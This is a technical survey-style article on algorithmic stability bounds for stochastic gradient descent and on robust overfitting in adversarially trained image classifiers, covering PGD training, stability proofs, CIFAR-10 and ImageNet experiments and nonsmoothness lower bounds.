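# Algorithmic stability and robust overfitting in adversarial training

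## Background: adversarial training and algorithmic stability

Adversarial training is a way of training a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, so that small, deliberate changes to its inputs do not cause errors. In an ordinary neural network, a change too slight for a person to notice can make the network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. At every step, adversarial training perturbs the training example to raise the model's loss, then updates the model's parameters on the perturbed example. The resulting models resist attack much better, but late in training their accuracy on attacked test images often falls while their accuracy on attacked training images still rises, a pattern researchers call robust overfitting.

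Algorithmic stability comes from statistical learning theory. A learning algorithm is stable if replacing a single example in its training set makes little difference to the model it produces. A stable algorithm cannot do much better on its training data than on new data. From 2021 on, several groups applied the idea to adversarial training to see whether a loss of stability could explain robust overfitting.

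### The min-max problem and one training step

Let z = (x, y) be an example with input x and label y, let θ be the model's parameters, and let g(θ; x, y) be an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

minimize over θ: E[h(θ; z)], where h(θ; z) = max { g(θ; x′, y) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }.

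The perturbation radius ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a chosen norm. Mądry and colleagues worked mainly with the ℓ∞ norm, under which every pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others. The function h is the robust loss, and the search for the maximizing x′ is the inner maximization. A small h guarantees that no perturbation within the radius can raise the loss much, however the attacker searches for one.

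For a linear classifier, pencil and paper suffice for the inner maximization. Suppose the predicted label is the sign of θ·x and the loss falls as the margin y(θ·x) grows. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation then shifts each coordinate by ε in whichever direction hurts, and the margin drops by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A deep network allows no such formula, because its loss is a complicated, non-concave function of the input. The usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss in small steps. Its sign version is

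x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ x⁽ᵏ⁾ + κ · sign(∇ₓ g(θ; x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) ].

Here κ is the attack's step size, separate from the training step size α, and Π projects any point outside the ball of radius ε onto the nearest point in it. In the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each pixel. Plain PGD uses the gradient instead of its sign. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single sign step of size ε from the clean image.

PGD can stop at a local maximum and miss a worse perturbation elsewhere in the ball. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The maxima it reached were far apart but had tightly clustered loss values, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based search seldom misses a much worse perturbation, though the experiment cannot rule out isolated ones.

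One step of training on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, runs as follows in their settings. The algorithm takes a training image and picks a random starting point within ε = 8 of it, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. It makes seven PGD steps of size 2 against the current parameters. It then holds the resulting image x̃ fixed, treats it as an ordinary training input, and updates

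θ ← θ − α ∇_θ g(θ; x̃, y).

Each time the same photograph comes up again, adversarial training computes a new attack against the updated model. The training inputs therefore depend on the model's parameters, unlike in ordinary training.

Following the gradient computed at x̃ might not lower the robust loss, because x̃ itself changes with θ. Danskin's theorem, a classical result on functions that are maxima of other functions, shows that this gradient does give a descent direction if x̃ is an exact maximizer and g is continuously differentiable. Neither condition holds for real networks, because common components such as ReLU units and max-pooling are not differentiable everywhere, and PGD finds only approximate maximizers. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead, in which the robust loss on training data fell steadily. Their best CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of clean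 test images and 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack. The second figure is a robust accuracy, which depends on the attack used to measure it.

### Risk, gap and excess risk

The min-max problem is defined over the whole distribution of examples, but training uses only a sample S of n of them. The population risk R(θ) = E[h(θ; z)] is the expected robust loss on a new example, and the empirical risk R_S(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ h(θ; zᵢ) is the average robust loss over the training set. The robust generalization gap is the difference R(θ) − R_S(θ), evaluated at the trained parameters and averaged over the draw of S. Replacing h with g gives the ordinary generalization gap.

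A small gap does not make a model good, since a model that has learned nothing does equally badly on both sets. The full measure is the excess risk, the distance of the trained model θ̂ from the best achievable one. Write θ_D for the minimizer of the population risk and θ_S for the minimizer of the empirical risk. Xing, Song and Cheng, in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, split the excess risk R(θ̂) − R(θ_D) into four parts:

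[R(θ̂) − R_S(θ̂)] + [R_S(θ̂) − R_S(θ_S)] + [R_S(θ_S) − R_S(θ_D)] + [R_S(θ_D) − R(θ_D)].

The last bracket has mean zero because θ_D does not depend on the sample. The one before it is never positive because θ_S minimizes R_S. That leaves the generalization gap plus the optimization error, which is how far the trained model's R_S is above the minimum. More training normally reduces the optimization error, but in robust overfitting the generalization gap grows faster than that error shrinks. Theory therefore needs to explain what bounds the gap as training continues.

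### Uniform stability

The older way to get such a bound is uniform convergence, which limits the gap for every model in a class at once, including the one the algorithm picks. It works badly when the class is very rich. Stability considers only how the algorithm's output depends on its data. Rogers and Wagner used stability in the 1970s for nearest-neighbour classifiers, whose class is too rich for the standard capacity bounds to be informative. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) set out the general framework in use today.

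Two training sets S and S′ of equal size are neighbouring datasets if they differ in exactly one example. Let A(S) be the parameters that an algorithm A returns on S. The algorithm has uniform stability γ if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every test point z,

E_A[ h(A(S); z) − h(A(S′); z) ] ≤ γ,

where the expectation runs over the algorithm's own randomness, such as the order in which it visits the examples. Bousquet and Elisseeff considered deterministic algorithms and removed an example where the modern definition replaces one. The change costs a factor of two at most, since a replacement is a removal followed by an insertion. The version for randomized algorithms is due to Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*.

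The condition is severe because one constant has to cover every test point and every pair of datasets, including pairs that no natural source of data would generate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes the condition as deliberately stringent. Weaker notions of stability average over datasets or test points instead.

Stability proofs for gradient methods usually bound how far the learned parameters move when the dataset changes. Uniform argument stability bounds E‖A(S) − A(S′)‖ over all neighbouring datasets. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) credits the explicit definition to Liu and colleagues (2017). If the loss is L-Lipschitz in θ, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance moved in parameter space, then argument stability δ implies uniform stability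 Lδ. The converse does not hold, because renumbering a network's hidden units can move its parameter vector a long way without changing any prediction.

The results so far concern loss, but robust overfitting is usually described in terms of accuracy. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, a deterministic classifier has uniform stability 0 when replacing a training example never changes whether a prediction is right, and 1 when some replacement changes this for at least one input. Bousquet and Elisseeff recognized this problem and instead used a loss that falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the margin grows. This loss can be stable, and because it is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, a bound on it also bounds the error rate. The resulting guarantee for accuracy is looser than the one for loss.

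They also noted that algorithms that simply minimize the empirical risk are generally not stable in this sense. Penalizing the size of the solution helps, and for kernel methods with penalty weight λ they proved uniform stability of order 1/(λn). Stopping gradient descent before it reaches the minimum also avoids fully minimizing the empirical risk, so the number of training steps will enter the analysis.

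### Why stability limits the gap

The proof rests on swapping one example. Draw two independent samples, S = (z₁, …, zₙ) and (z′₁, …, z′ₙ), and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with zᵢ replaced by z′ᵢ. In the pair (S, zᵢ), the test point belongs to the training set. In the pair (S⁽ⁱ⁾, z′ᵢ) it does too, and since all the examples come independently from one distribution, the two pairs have the same distribution. The expected empirical risk is therefore

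E[R_S(A(S))] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[h(A(S); zᵢ)] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[h(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′ᵢ)].

The point z′ᵢ is new to a model trained on S, so the expected population risk is

E[R(A(S))] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[h(A(S); z′ᵢ)].

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the expected gap:

E[R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ h(A(S); z′ᵢ) − h(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′ᵢ) ].

Each term on the right compares two models, trained on neighbouring datasets, at a single test point. Uniform stability bounds each term by γ, so the expected gap is at most γ.

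For example, suppose an algorithm merely memorizes its training set, so it has loss 0 on every stored example and loss 1 everywhere else. It has loss 1 at z′ᵢ when trained on S and loss 0 there when trained on S⁽ⁱ⁾. Every term therefore equals 1, and so does the gap.

The expected generalization gap equals the average effect of swapping one training example, measured at the swapped point. The argument is loose only in its last step, which bounds this average by the worst case γ. A large expected gap therefore implies a large γ, but γ can also be large when the gap is small, if the swaps with large effects are rare in real data.

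### The bound for stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws one training example z at random at each step and moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss on z: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇h(θₜ; z). Hardt and colleagues bounded its stability by comparing two runs. Both start from the same parameters and draw examples from the same positions in the dataset at every step, but one trains on S and the other on a neighbouring dataset S′. Let δₜ be the distance between their parameter vectors after t steps, so δ₀ = 0. Assume h is convex in θ, L-Lipschitz, and β-smooth (its gradient changes by at most β times the change in θ).

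With probability 1 − 1/n, the position drawn holds the same example in both datasets, and both runs take a gradient step on the same function. From parameters u and v, the squared distance after the step is

‖u − v‖² − 2α⟨∇h(u) − ∇h(v), u − v⟩ + α²‖∇h(u) − ∇h(v)‖².

This is the step where the proof uses smoothness. For a function that is both convex and β-smooth, the inner product in the middle term is at least (1/β)‖∇h(u) − ∇h(v)‖². The new squared distance is then at most

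‖u − v‖² − (2α/β − α²)‖∇h(u) − ∇h(v)‖²,

which does not exceed ‖u − v‖² as long as α ≤ 2/β. A shared example never pushes the runs apart. The one-dimensional loss βθ²/2 shows where the limit on the step size comes from: a step multiplies θ by 1 − αβ, and this factor stays between −1 and 1 exactly when α ≤ 2/β. The sharper the curvature, the shorter the permitted step.

With probability 1/n, the runs draw the position where the datasets differ. Their gradients may then point in opposite directions, but neither is longer than L, so the distance grows by at most 2αL. Together the two cases give

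E[δₜ₊₁] ≤ E[δₜ] + 2αL/n.

After T steps the expected distance is at most 2αLT/n, which is a bound on uniform argument stability. Multiplying by L turns it into a bound on the loss, and the swap argument turns that into a bound on the gap:

expected generalization gap ≤ 2L²αT/n.

With steps of varying size, the sum of the step sizes takes the place of αT.

Take L = 1, α = 0.01, T = 10,000 and n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The bound is 2 × 0.01 × 10,000 / 50,000 = 0.004. The arithmetic is easy to picture. Ten thousand draws from fifty thousand examples hit any given one 0.2 times on average, and each hit separates the runs by at most 0.02. In about 82% of such paired runs the differing example never comes up at all, and the two models are identical. After a hundred passes over the data, or five million steps, the bound has risen to 2, which is no information about a loss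 that lies between 0 and 1. (Training on batches changes little. A batch of b examples is b times as likely to contain the differing one, but gives it 1/b of the weight, so T simply counts updates.)

The 0.004 figure is also an average over training sets. The 2002 framework has a high-probability bound, but for a loss between 0 and 1 it contains a term that grows like γ√n. For a deterministic algorithm with γ = 0.004 and n = 50,000, the bound on the gap is about 2.2 at 95% confidence, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1. Feldman and Vondrák later removed most of this growth with n. In the form that Xing and colleagues use, the gap is, up to constants, at most the stability term times logarithms of n, plus a term of order 1/√n.

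No analysis can remove the stability bound's linear growth in T for all convex losses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, constructed a smooth convex loss and a pair of neighbouring datasets for which the stability constant grows in proportion to αT/n. This example is a worst case, and they noted that in practice generalization does not usually worsen with more iterations. The growth disappears if the loss is μ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at a rate of at least μ in every direction. Each update on a shared example then shrinks the distance between the runs by a factor of 1 − αμ, and the bound becomes 2L²/(μn) for any T.

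Hardt and colleagues combined the convex stability bound with a classical convergence result for the average of the SGD iterates, started at distance D from the minimizer. The optimization error is at most D²/(2αT) + L²α/2, which falls with T, while the stability term rises with T. At a fixed step size, further steps therefore worsen the guarantee beyond some point. If the step size is chosen to suit the planned length of the run, however, the combined bound levels off at √2·DL/√n above the minimum empirical risk, however many passes the run makes. In this theory, more steps harm generalization only by increasing the total distance the parameters can travel.

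Most of these assumptions still hold when the robust loss replaces an ordinary one, because a maximum of convex functions is convex and a maximum of L-Lipschitz functions is L-Lipschitz. But Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) stress in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* that the maximum is in general not smooth even when g is, so the argument about shared examples no longer holds.

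### Without convexity

Neural network losses are not convex, so a step on a shared example can move the runs further apart even when the loss is smooth. Smoothness guarantees only that each step multiplies the distance by at most 1 + αβ. With a constant step size, these factors compound to (1 + αβ)ᵀ over T steps, which is about 10⁴³ for α = 0.01, β = 1 and T = 10,000. Zhang and colleagues gave examples of losses for which the distance does grow exponentially in T, so a better bound at constant step size needs a further assumption about the loss or the data.

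Hardt and colleagues kept the growth in check by letting the steps decay, αₜ ≤ c/t for a constant c. The steps then sum to about c log T, and the compounded factor is a power of T. Their other observation was that SGD is unlikely to meet the differing example early. The chance of drawing it within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, and until it comes up the two runs coincide. By the time they do separate, the steps are small. For a loss between 0 and 1, this gives

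γ ≤ t₀/n + (2L²/(β(n − 1))) · (T/t₀)^(βc).

The first term covers the runs in which the example came up early, and the second covers the growth in the other runs. Choosing t₀ to balance the two yields a bound of order T^q/n with q = βc/(βc + 1), which is below 1. The bound grows like √T/n if βc = 1 and like T^0.9/n if βc = 9. Full-batch gradient descent uses every example from the first step, so it has no initial period without the example, and Hardt and colleagues could not prove a reasonable stability bound for it on nonconvex losses. Zhang and colleagues later sharpened the SGD bound to order T^(βc)/n^(1 + βc), which is smaller over a wide range of T, and proved a matching lower bound.

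Steps of order 1/t simplify the theorem but slow down training. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* that practitioners rarely use them. In their CIFAR-10 runs with ResNet-18, a standard image network, steps of order 1/√t trained faster and reached better final accuracy. They proved a stability bound for this slower decay in certain homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Only the direction of the weight vector then affects the predicted class, and a step of order 1/√t can turn that direction by only about 1/t. The proof requires noisy labels and a training loss bounded away from zero, so it doesn't cover networks that fit their training data perfectly. The 2015 analysis also left out momentum, which most practical training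 adds to SGD. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) addresses this gap for smooth convex losses.

To test how well the nonconvex theory describes real networks, Hardt and colleagues ran experiments with ordinary, non-adversarial training. They trained pairs of networks from the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example, and recorded the distance between the parameters every 100 updates. On CIFAR-10 they used a constant step size and switched off weight decay, dropout and data augmentation. Halving the step size α roughly halved the generalization gap, as a bound proportional to α would suggest. Parameter distance and the generalization gap tended to rise together, which the theory does not require. When the differing example was moved to the start of training, the runs could separate much faster, consistent with the argument about early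 draws. However, the distance grew more slowly than linearly in T, while the proof allows exponential growth in this setting, and Hardt and colleagues called their bounds pessimistic.

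## What robust overfitting looks like in experiments

In ordinary deep learning, people commonly train for as long as their compute budget allows, because test loss tends to keep falling with training loss even after the network fits its training set perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training this long in adversarial training makes the network perform worse on adversarially perturbed test examples. They called this robust overfitting.

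### The learning curve

They started by repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a Wide ResNet, an image network with more channels per layer than usual. Theirs had 28 layers and a width factor of 10. The attack took ten PGD steps of size 2/255 inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε = 8/255, the same radius as before but with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255. SGD ran for 200 epochs, or passes over the training set, in batches of 128. The step size α, which experimental papers call the learning rate, started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.01 at epoch 100 and to 0.001 at epoch 150.

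Nothing looked unusual for the first 100 epochs. When the learning rate dropped, robust test error (100% minus robust accuracy) fell suddenly and reached 43.2% shortly afterwards. It then rose, with most of the increase coming soon after the learning rate drop, and averaged 51.4% over the last five epochs. Robust training error kept falling. Robust loss, which is the quantity stability bounds concern, also fell on the training set and rose on the test set.

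The same pattern appeared on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). It occurred under ℓ2 attacks too, which limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. Most of these runs used PreActResNet-18, a smaller network, and the ImageNet runs used ResNet-50. The table gives test error in percent at the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error and at the end of training.

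| Dataset | Attack | Robust error, best | Robust error, end | Clean error, best | Clean error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
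| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 40.1 | 63.2 |

Robust error rose in all eight settings, while clean error fell slightly in five of them. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test error makes the reported error too low, but apparently not by much. When Rice and colleagues instead used 1,000 held-out training images to choose the checkpoint, a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 46.9% robust test error, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error.

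The ImageNet rows are the most dramatic but the least reliable. Rice and colleagues continued training released models instead of starting from scratch, and the error swung widely from epoch to epoch (its standard deviation over the last five epochs was 8.9 points in the ℓ∞ run). They also give three different values for the ℓ2 radius in different parts of the paper.

Robust overfitting also occurs with other training methods. On CIFAR-10, robust error rose from 45.0% to 50.6% with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean error against robust error. Of four combinations of network and schedule tested with ℓ∞ TRADES, only the smaller network on a 100-epoch schedule showed no decline in robust performance, and that schedule ended before the model had converged.

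### Learning-rate schedules

Because robust overfitting began right after the learning rate dropped, Rice and colleagues tried four gentler schedules. Three lowered the rate gradually: in small steps over 500 epochs, linearly, or along a cosine curve. The fourth, a cyclic schedule, raised the rate and then lowered it. With most of these schedules, robust test error changed more smoothly but still eventually rose. The cyclic schedule was a partial exception, because its best checkpoint came near the end of the run. None of the four produced a checkpoint as good as the abrupt schedule's best.

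Robust overfitting can also begin without an abrupt drop in the learning rate. On SVHN, where the rate started at 0.01, robust test error began to rise before any drop, after only nine epochs in the ℓ2 run. Rice and colleagues suggested that the rate was already below some threshold at which robust overfitting sets in. Their ImageNet runs are consistent with this. The ℓ∞ model, already at a rate of 0.001, got worse with no further drop, while the ℓ2 model held steady until its rate fell to 0.001.

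Two later runs are harder to explain with a learning-rate threshold. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a smooth cyclic schedule, once over 400 epochs and once over 800. Robust accuracy peaked at epoch 86 in the shorter run and epoch 88 in the longer one, even though the two runs had different learning rates at the same epoch. The number of passes over the data therefore predicted the peak better here than the position in the schedule did. The comparison with Rice and colleagues is not direct, since Wang and colleagues used TRADES and averaged the weights during training, but it is a reason to doubt that the learning rate alone explains robust overfitting.

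### Bigger networks and longer training

In ordinary training, test error often follows a double descent curve as networks grow. It falls, rises around the size at which the network can just fit its training set, and then falls again. Researchers often cite this to explain why very large networks generalize well. Longer training also makes a model more complex in a sense, so one might expect robust test error to eventually fall again too.

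Rice and colleagues tested this by training Wide ResNets with width factors up to 20. Robust test error showed double descent as width increased. It kept falling past a width factor of 5, even though networks of that size were still far from fitting the attacked training images perfectly. Doubling the width factor from 10 to 20 lowered robust test error from 43.2% to 41.8% at the best checkpoint, and from 51.4% to 48.8% at the end of training. But at every width, training past the best checkpoint raised robust error on the test set while lowering it on the training set.

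A capacity bound that depends only on the architecture has the same value at epoch 100 as at epoch 200, so it can't explain a decline in robust test accuracy within one run. To do so, it would also have to include something that changes during training, such as the size of the weights. Stability bounds depend on the number and size of the training steps, so they could in principle explain the decline.

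### Replications

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, trained on CIFAR-10 with a much weaker attack of three PGD steps of size 7/255, again with ε = 8/255. Test error under the same attack began to rise after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, so the model lost robustness even to the weak attack it was trained against. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports the same peak and decline in robustness for a ResNet-18 trained with ten PGD steps and tested with twenty.

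Robust overfitting occurs across optimizers and network families. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, compared the best and last checkpoints over 100 epochs of training. With SGD on PreActResNet-18, robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attack fell from 45.8% to 41.7%, while clean accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.4%. Robust accuracy also fell from 31.0% to 26.2% for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, trained with SGD. With Muon, a newer optimizer that orthogonalizes each weight matrix's update, it fell from 46.7% to 43.8% for a 34-layer Wide ResNet. A wider version of that network, also trained with Muon, showed no decline (46.6% at best, 46.8% at the last checkpoint), so the effect is very common but not inevitable. Yan and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with SGD against a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks.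 Its ℓ∞ accuracy, measured on 2,000 images, fell from 22.2% to 8.4%, which lends some support to the noisy ImageNet results of 2020.

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at perturbation radii of ε = 2, 4, 6 and 8/255, with the same drops in learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. The late decline was more severe at the larger radii and comparatively slight at 2/255.

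Above 8/255 the trend reversed. Between the best and last checkpoints, robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5% at ε = 8/255, from 38.7% to 34.1% at 12/255, and from 31.3% to 28.1% at 16/255. The loss shrank from 5.3 to 3.2 percentage points but stayed nearly constant as a share of the best accuracy, at 11%, 12% and 10%. Much of the reversal may have occurred because the models trained at larger radii had less robust accuracy to lose.

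*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines the test images that the model classifies correctly under attack at the best checkpoint but not at the last. The final model still classifies these images correctly without an attack. Its decision boundary has moved closer to them without crossing them, which is consistent with the clean accuracies in most of the experiments above.

### Large gaps and sudden collapses

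Robust overfitting requires robust test error to rise during training, so a large robust generalization gap is not enough. Suppose robust training error falls from 40% to 10% while robust test error stays at 47%. The gap has grown from 7 points to 37, but the model has become no worse on new images. Conversely, when Rice and colleagues penalized large weights heavily, the training and test curves coincided, but the networks ended up with higher robust test error than they did under milder penalties.

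Papers do not always distinguish the generalization gap from the late decline in robust test accuracy. Tian and Mao, for instance, introduce robust overfitting as the general difficulty of generalizing from adversarial training, and they test their theory by measuring gaps. An intervention that narrows the gap may not stop the late decline, so it matters which of the two an experiment measured.

Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure from robust overfitting. It affects training with single-step attacks such as the fast gradient sign method, which researchers use because they require little compute. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, describe it as an abrupt collapse to almost zero robust accuracy while clean accuracy stays high. Robust overfitting lowers robust accuracy gradually over many epochs and usually leaves most of it intact.

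Catastrophic overfitting also differs from robust overfitting in that it shows up on the training set. The model resists the single-step attack used in training, but a multi-step attack still defeats it, even on the training images. Running PGD on one training batch is therefore enough to detect the problem, as Rice and colleagues pointed out. No such check can detect robust overfitting, because the model does resist attacks on the training set. In the min-max problem, catastrophic overfitting is a failure of the inner maximization. The true robust loss h is high on both training and test data, so the robust generalization gap may even be small, and stability does little to explain the failure.

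Rice and colleagues observed robust overfitting without catastrophic overfitting. Long training on CIFAR-10 with a single attack step of size 10/255 ended in catastrophic overfitting. Reducing the step to 7/255 prevented this, but robust test error still rose from a low of 53.7% to 59.8% by the end of training.

Catastrophic overfitting is also more erratic. Pan and Yao trained each method with three random seeds on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The standard deviation was 5.3 points for a common single-step method with random starts and 0.08 points for ordinary PGD training. They interpreted the larger spread as a sign that the single-step method is susceptible to catastrophic overfitting and sensitive to the random start.

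### Facts an explanation must account for

Four regularities stand out, each with some exceptions.

- Standard training rarely shows the problem, and even within one adversarially trained network, clean accuracy often improves while robust accuracy falls. An explanation that applies equally to any long training run would predict too much.

- On the usual step schedule, the decline starts soon after the first drop in the learning rate (robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108 in one of Wei and colleagues' runs). This timing is a problem for the simplest stability bound, the one for smooth convex losses, which grows with the sum of the step sizes. On the schedule of Rice and colleagues, about 95% of that sum accumulates in the first 100 epochs. The bound rises fastest while robust test error is still behaving normally, and it has nearly stopped rising when the decline begins.

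- The decline grows with ε up to about 8/255. Beyond that it shrinks in absolute terms and stays roughly constant relative to the best accuracy.

- More data weakens it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy fell by 9.2 points from its peak with the original 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, by 4.9 points with 100,000 generated images added, and by only 0.2 points with 500,000, although the number of training updates was the same each time.

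## The view that nonsmoothness makes adversarial training unstable

The stability bound for SGD on convex losses uses smoothness only to show that a step on a training example shared by both runs never moves them further apart. Xing and colleagues argued that this guarantee fails in adversarial training even when the clean loss is smooth, because maximizing over perturbations puts kinks in the loss. In their view, the kinks make adversarial training less stable than ordinary training, which explains why it generalizes worse.

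### How an attack creates kinks

The effect already appears in regression with a single parameter. Let the model predict xθ for a number x, with squared loss (xθ − y)². An attacker who can shift x by up to ε can shift the prediction by up to ε|θ| in either direction, and will choose the direction that increases the error. The robust loss is therefore

h(θ) = (|xθ − y| + ε|θ|)².

With x = y = 1 and ε = 0.1, the robust loss is (1 − 1.1θ)² for negative θ, (1 − 0.9θ)² between 0 and 1, and (1.1θ − 1)² above 1. Its slope jumps from −2.2 to −1.8 at θ = 0 and from −0.18 to 0.22 at θ = 1. Both jumps are 0.4, or 4ε|y| in general. The robust loss and the clean loss (θ − 1)² both have their minimum at θ = 1, but the robust loss has a kink there, while the clean loss has no kinks and flattens out towards the minimum.

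The corner exists because the worst attack changes at θ = 1. Just below this value the prediction is too low, so the attacker lowers it further by moving x to 0.9. Just above it the prediction is too high, so the attacker raises it further by moving x to 1.1. An arbitrarily small change in θ across this point therefore flips both the attack and the gradient.

Now suppose two runs are very close together, on either side of θ = 1, and both take a step of size α = 0.01 on this same example. The lower run moves up by 0.0018 and the upper run moves down by 0.0022, so they cross and end up almost 0.004 apart. With a smooth convex loss and a small enough step, the distance between them could not grow. In one dimension the added distance does not last, because the next step sends both runs back across the kink and roughly restores the original distance. In many dimensions, the separations added by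 successive steps can point in different directions and accumulate.

Xing and colleagues identified two places where the robust loss has kinks. The first is a set of parameter values that does not depend on the data, such as θ = 0 in linear regression. The second is wherever the model fits an example almost perfectly. The loss is nearly flat in the input there, so no attack direction is clearly better than another, and numerical attacks become erratic. This would help explain why robust overfitting appears late in training, since a model fits more of its training examples as training goes on.

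However, the kink at a perfect fit depends on the squared loss. For a linear classifier with logistic loss under an ℓ2 attack, the worst perturbation always lies along θ, and its sign depends only on the label. The only remaining kink is at θ = 0, which training normally leaves in its first steps. Networks have another possible source of kinks. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss around an image has many separate local maxima of nearly equal height. If a small parameter update lets one maximum overtake another, the worst attack jumps to a different point in the ball, and the gradient can change abruptly too.

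### Stability without smoothness

Bassily and colleagues had already worked out how stable SGD is on convex losses with kinks, in ordinary training. Their proof follows the two runs as before and compares them after a step on a shared example. In the smooth case, the inner-product term in the squared distance was large enough to cancel the last term, α²‖∇h(u) − ∇h(v)‖². Convexity alone guarantees only that the inner product is not negative, so the last term survives. Each gradient has length at most L, and the squared distance can therefore grow by up to 4L²α² at every step. Over T steps this adds up to a distance of 2Lα√T. Steps on the differing example contribute a further term of order LαT/n, as in the smooth case. Together,

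E‖A(S) − A(S′)‖ ≤ 4L(α√T + αT/n).

The first term does not shrink as n grows because it comes from the shared examples. A larger dataset makes the differing example rarer, but a single step on it is enough to separate the runs, and after that every shared example can drive them further apart. A larger dataset helps only during the first pass, when the runs may not have separated yet and, for SGD, the first term has an extra factor of T/n.

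With L = 1, α = 0.01 and n = 50,000, the smooth bound after one pass over the data is 0.02, while the nonsmooth bound is about 9, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. For a fixed number of passes K, the first term of the nonsmooth bound is proportional to α√(Kn), so at a constant step size the guarantee gets worse as the dataset grows.

A smaller step size can restore the guarantee, but only with many more updates. The optimization error is of order 1/(αT) + α, so αT must be at least of order √n to bring it down to 1/√n, the best possible rate. For the stability term to match that rate, α√T must be at most of order 1/√n. Dividing one condition by the other shows that T must be at least of order n². The choice T = n² with α = n^(−3/2) satisfies both conditions. Xing and colleagues derived the same choice for adversarial training and called it impractical. For CIFAR-10 it means 2.5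 billion updates with a step size of about 9 × 10⁻⁸, which is some 32,000 times as many updates as a 200-epoch run in batches of 128. Each update also requires computing a new attack.

### A lower bound for adversarial training

Because the robust loss inherits convexity and the Lipschitz constant L, the upper bound carries over to adversarial training directly. An upper bound alone cannot show that adversarial training is unstable, though. The more important result of Xing and colleagues is a lower bound: there exist a smooth convex clean loss, a radius ε and a pair of neighbouring datasets for which the expected distance between the two runs is at least a constant times

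min{1, T/n} · α√T + αT/n.

This matches the upper bound up to constants.

The proof adapts a construction by Bassily and colleagues. In the original, the loss on nearly all examples is the largest of 0, θ₁ − ν, θ₂ − ν, …, θₘ − ν, with ν tiny. One dataset contains only these examples, and the other also contains a single odd example whose gradient step raises every coordinate slightly. Training on each dataset starts at θ = 0, where the common examples have zero gradient, so without the odd example the parameters never move. With it, all the coordinates eventually rise just above ν. The gradient then points along the largest coordinate. A step lowers that coordinate by α, which makes another coordinate the largest, so the next step goes in a new direction perpendicular to the last. After k such steps, the parameters are about α√k from where they started.

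For adversarial training, Xing and colleagues replaced the sharp maximum with a smooth approximation and relied on the attack to restore the nonsmoothness. The clean loss depends on θ − x, so when the attack lowers one coordinate of x, that coordinate of θ − x becomes the largest. The gradient again points along that coordinate, and the rest of the argument still holds.

The construction's relevance to real training is doubtful, mainly because of its starting point. It also needs many dimensions, at least the smaller of T and 1/α², but neural networks have plenty. Bassily and colleagues acknowledged that random initialization would keep the run away from the region where their loss is sharply kinked, or let it reach that region harmlessly. The adversarial version also starts at exactly zero, whereas networks start from random weights.

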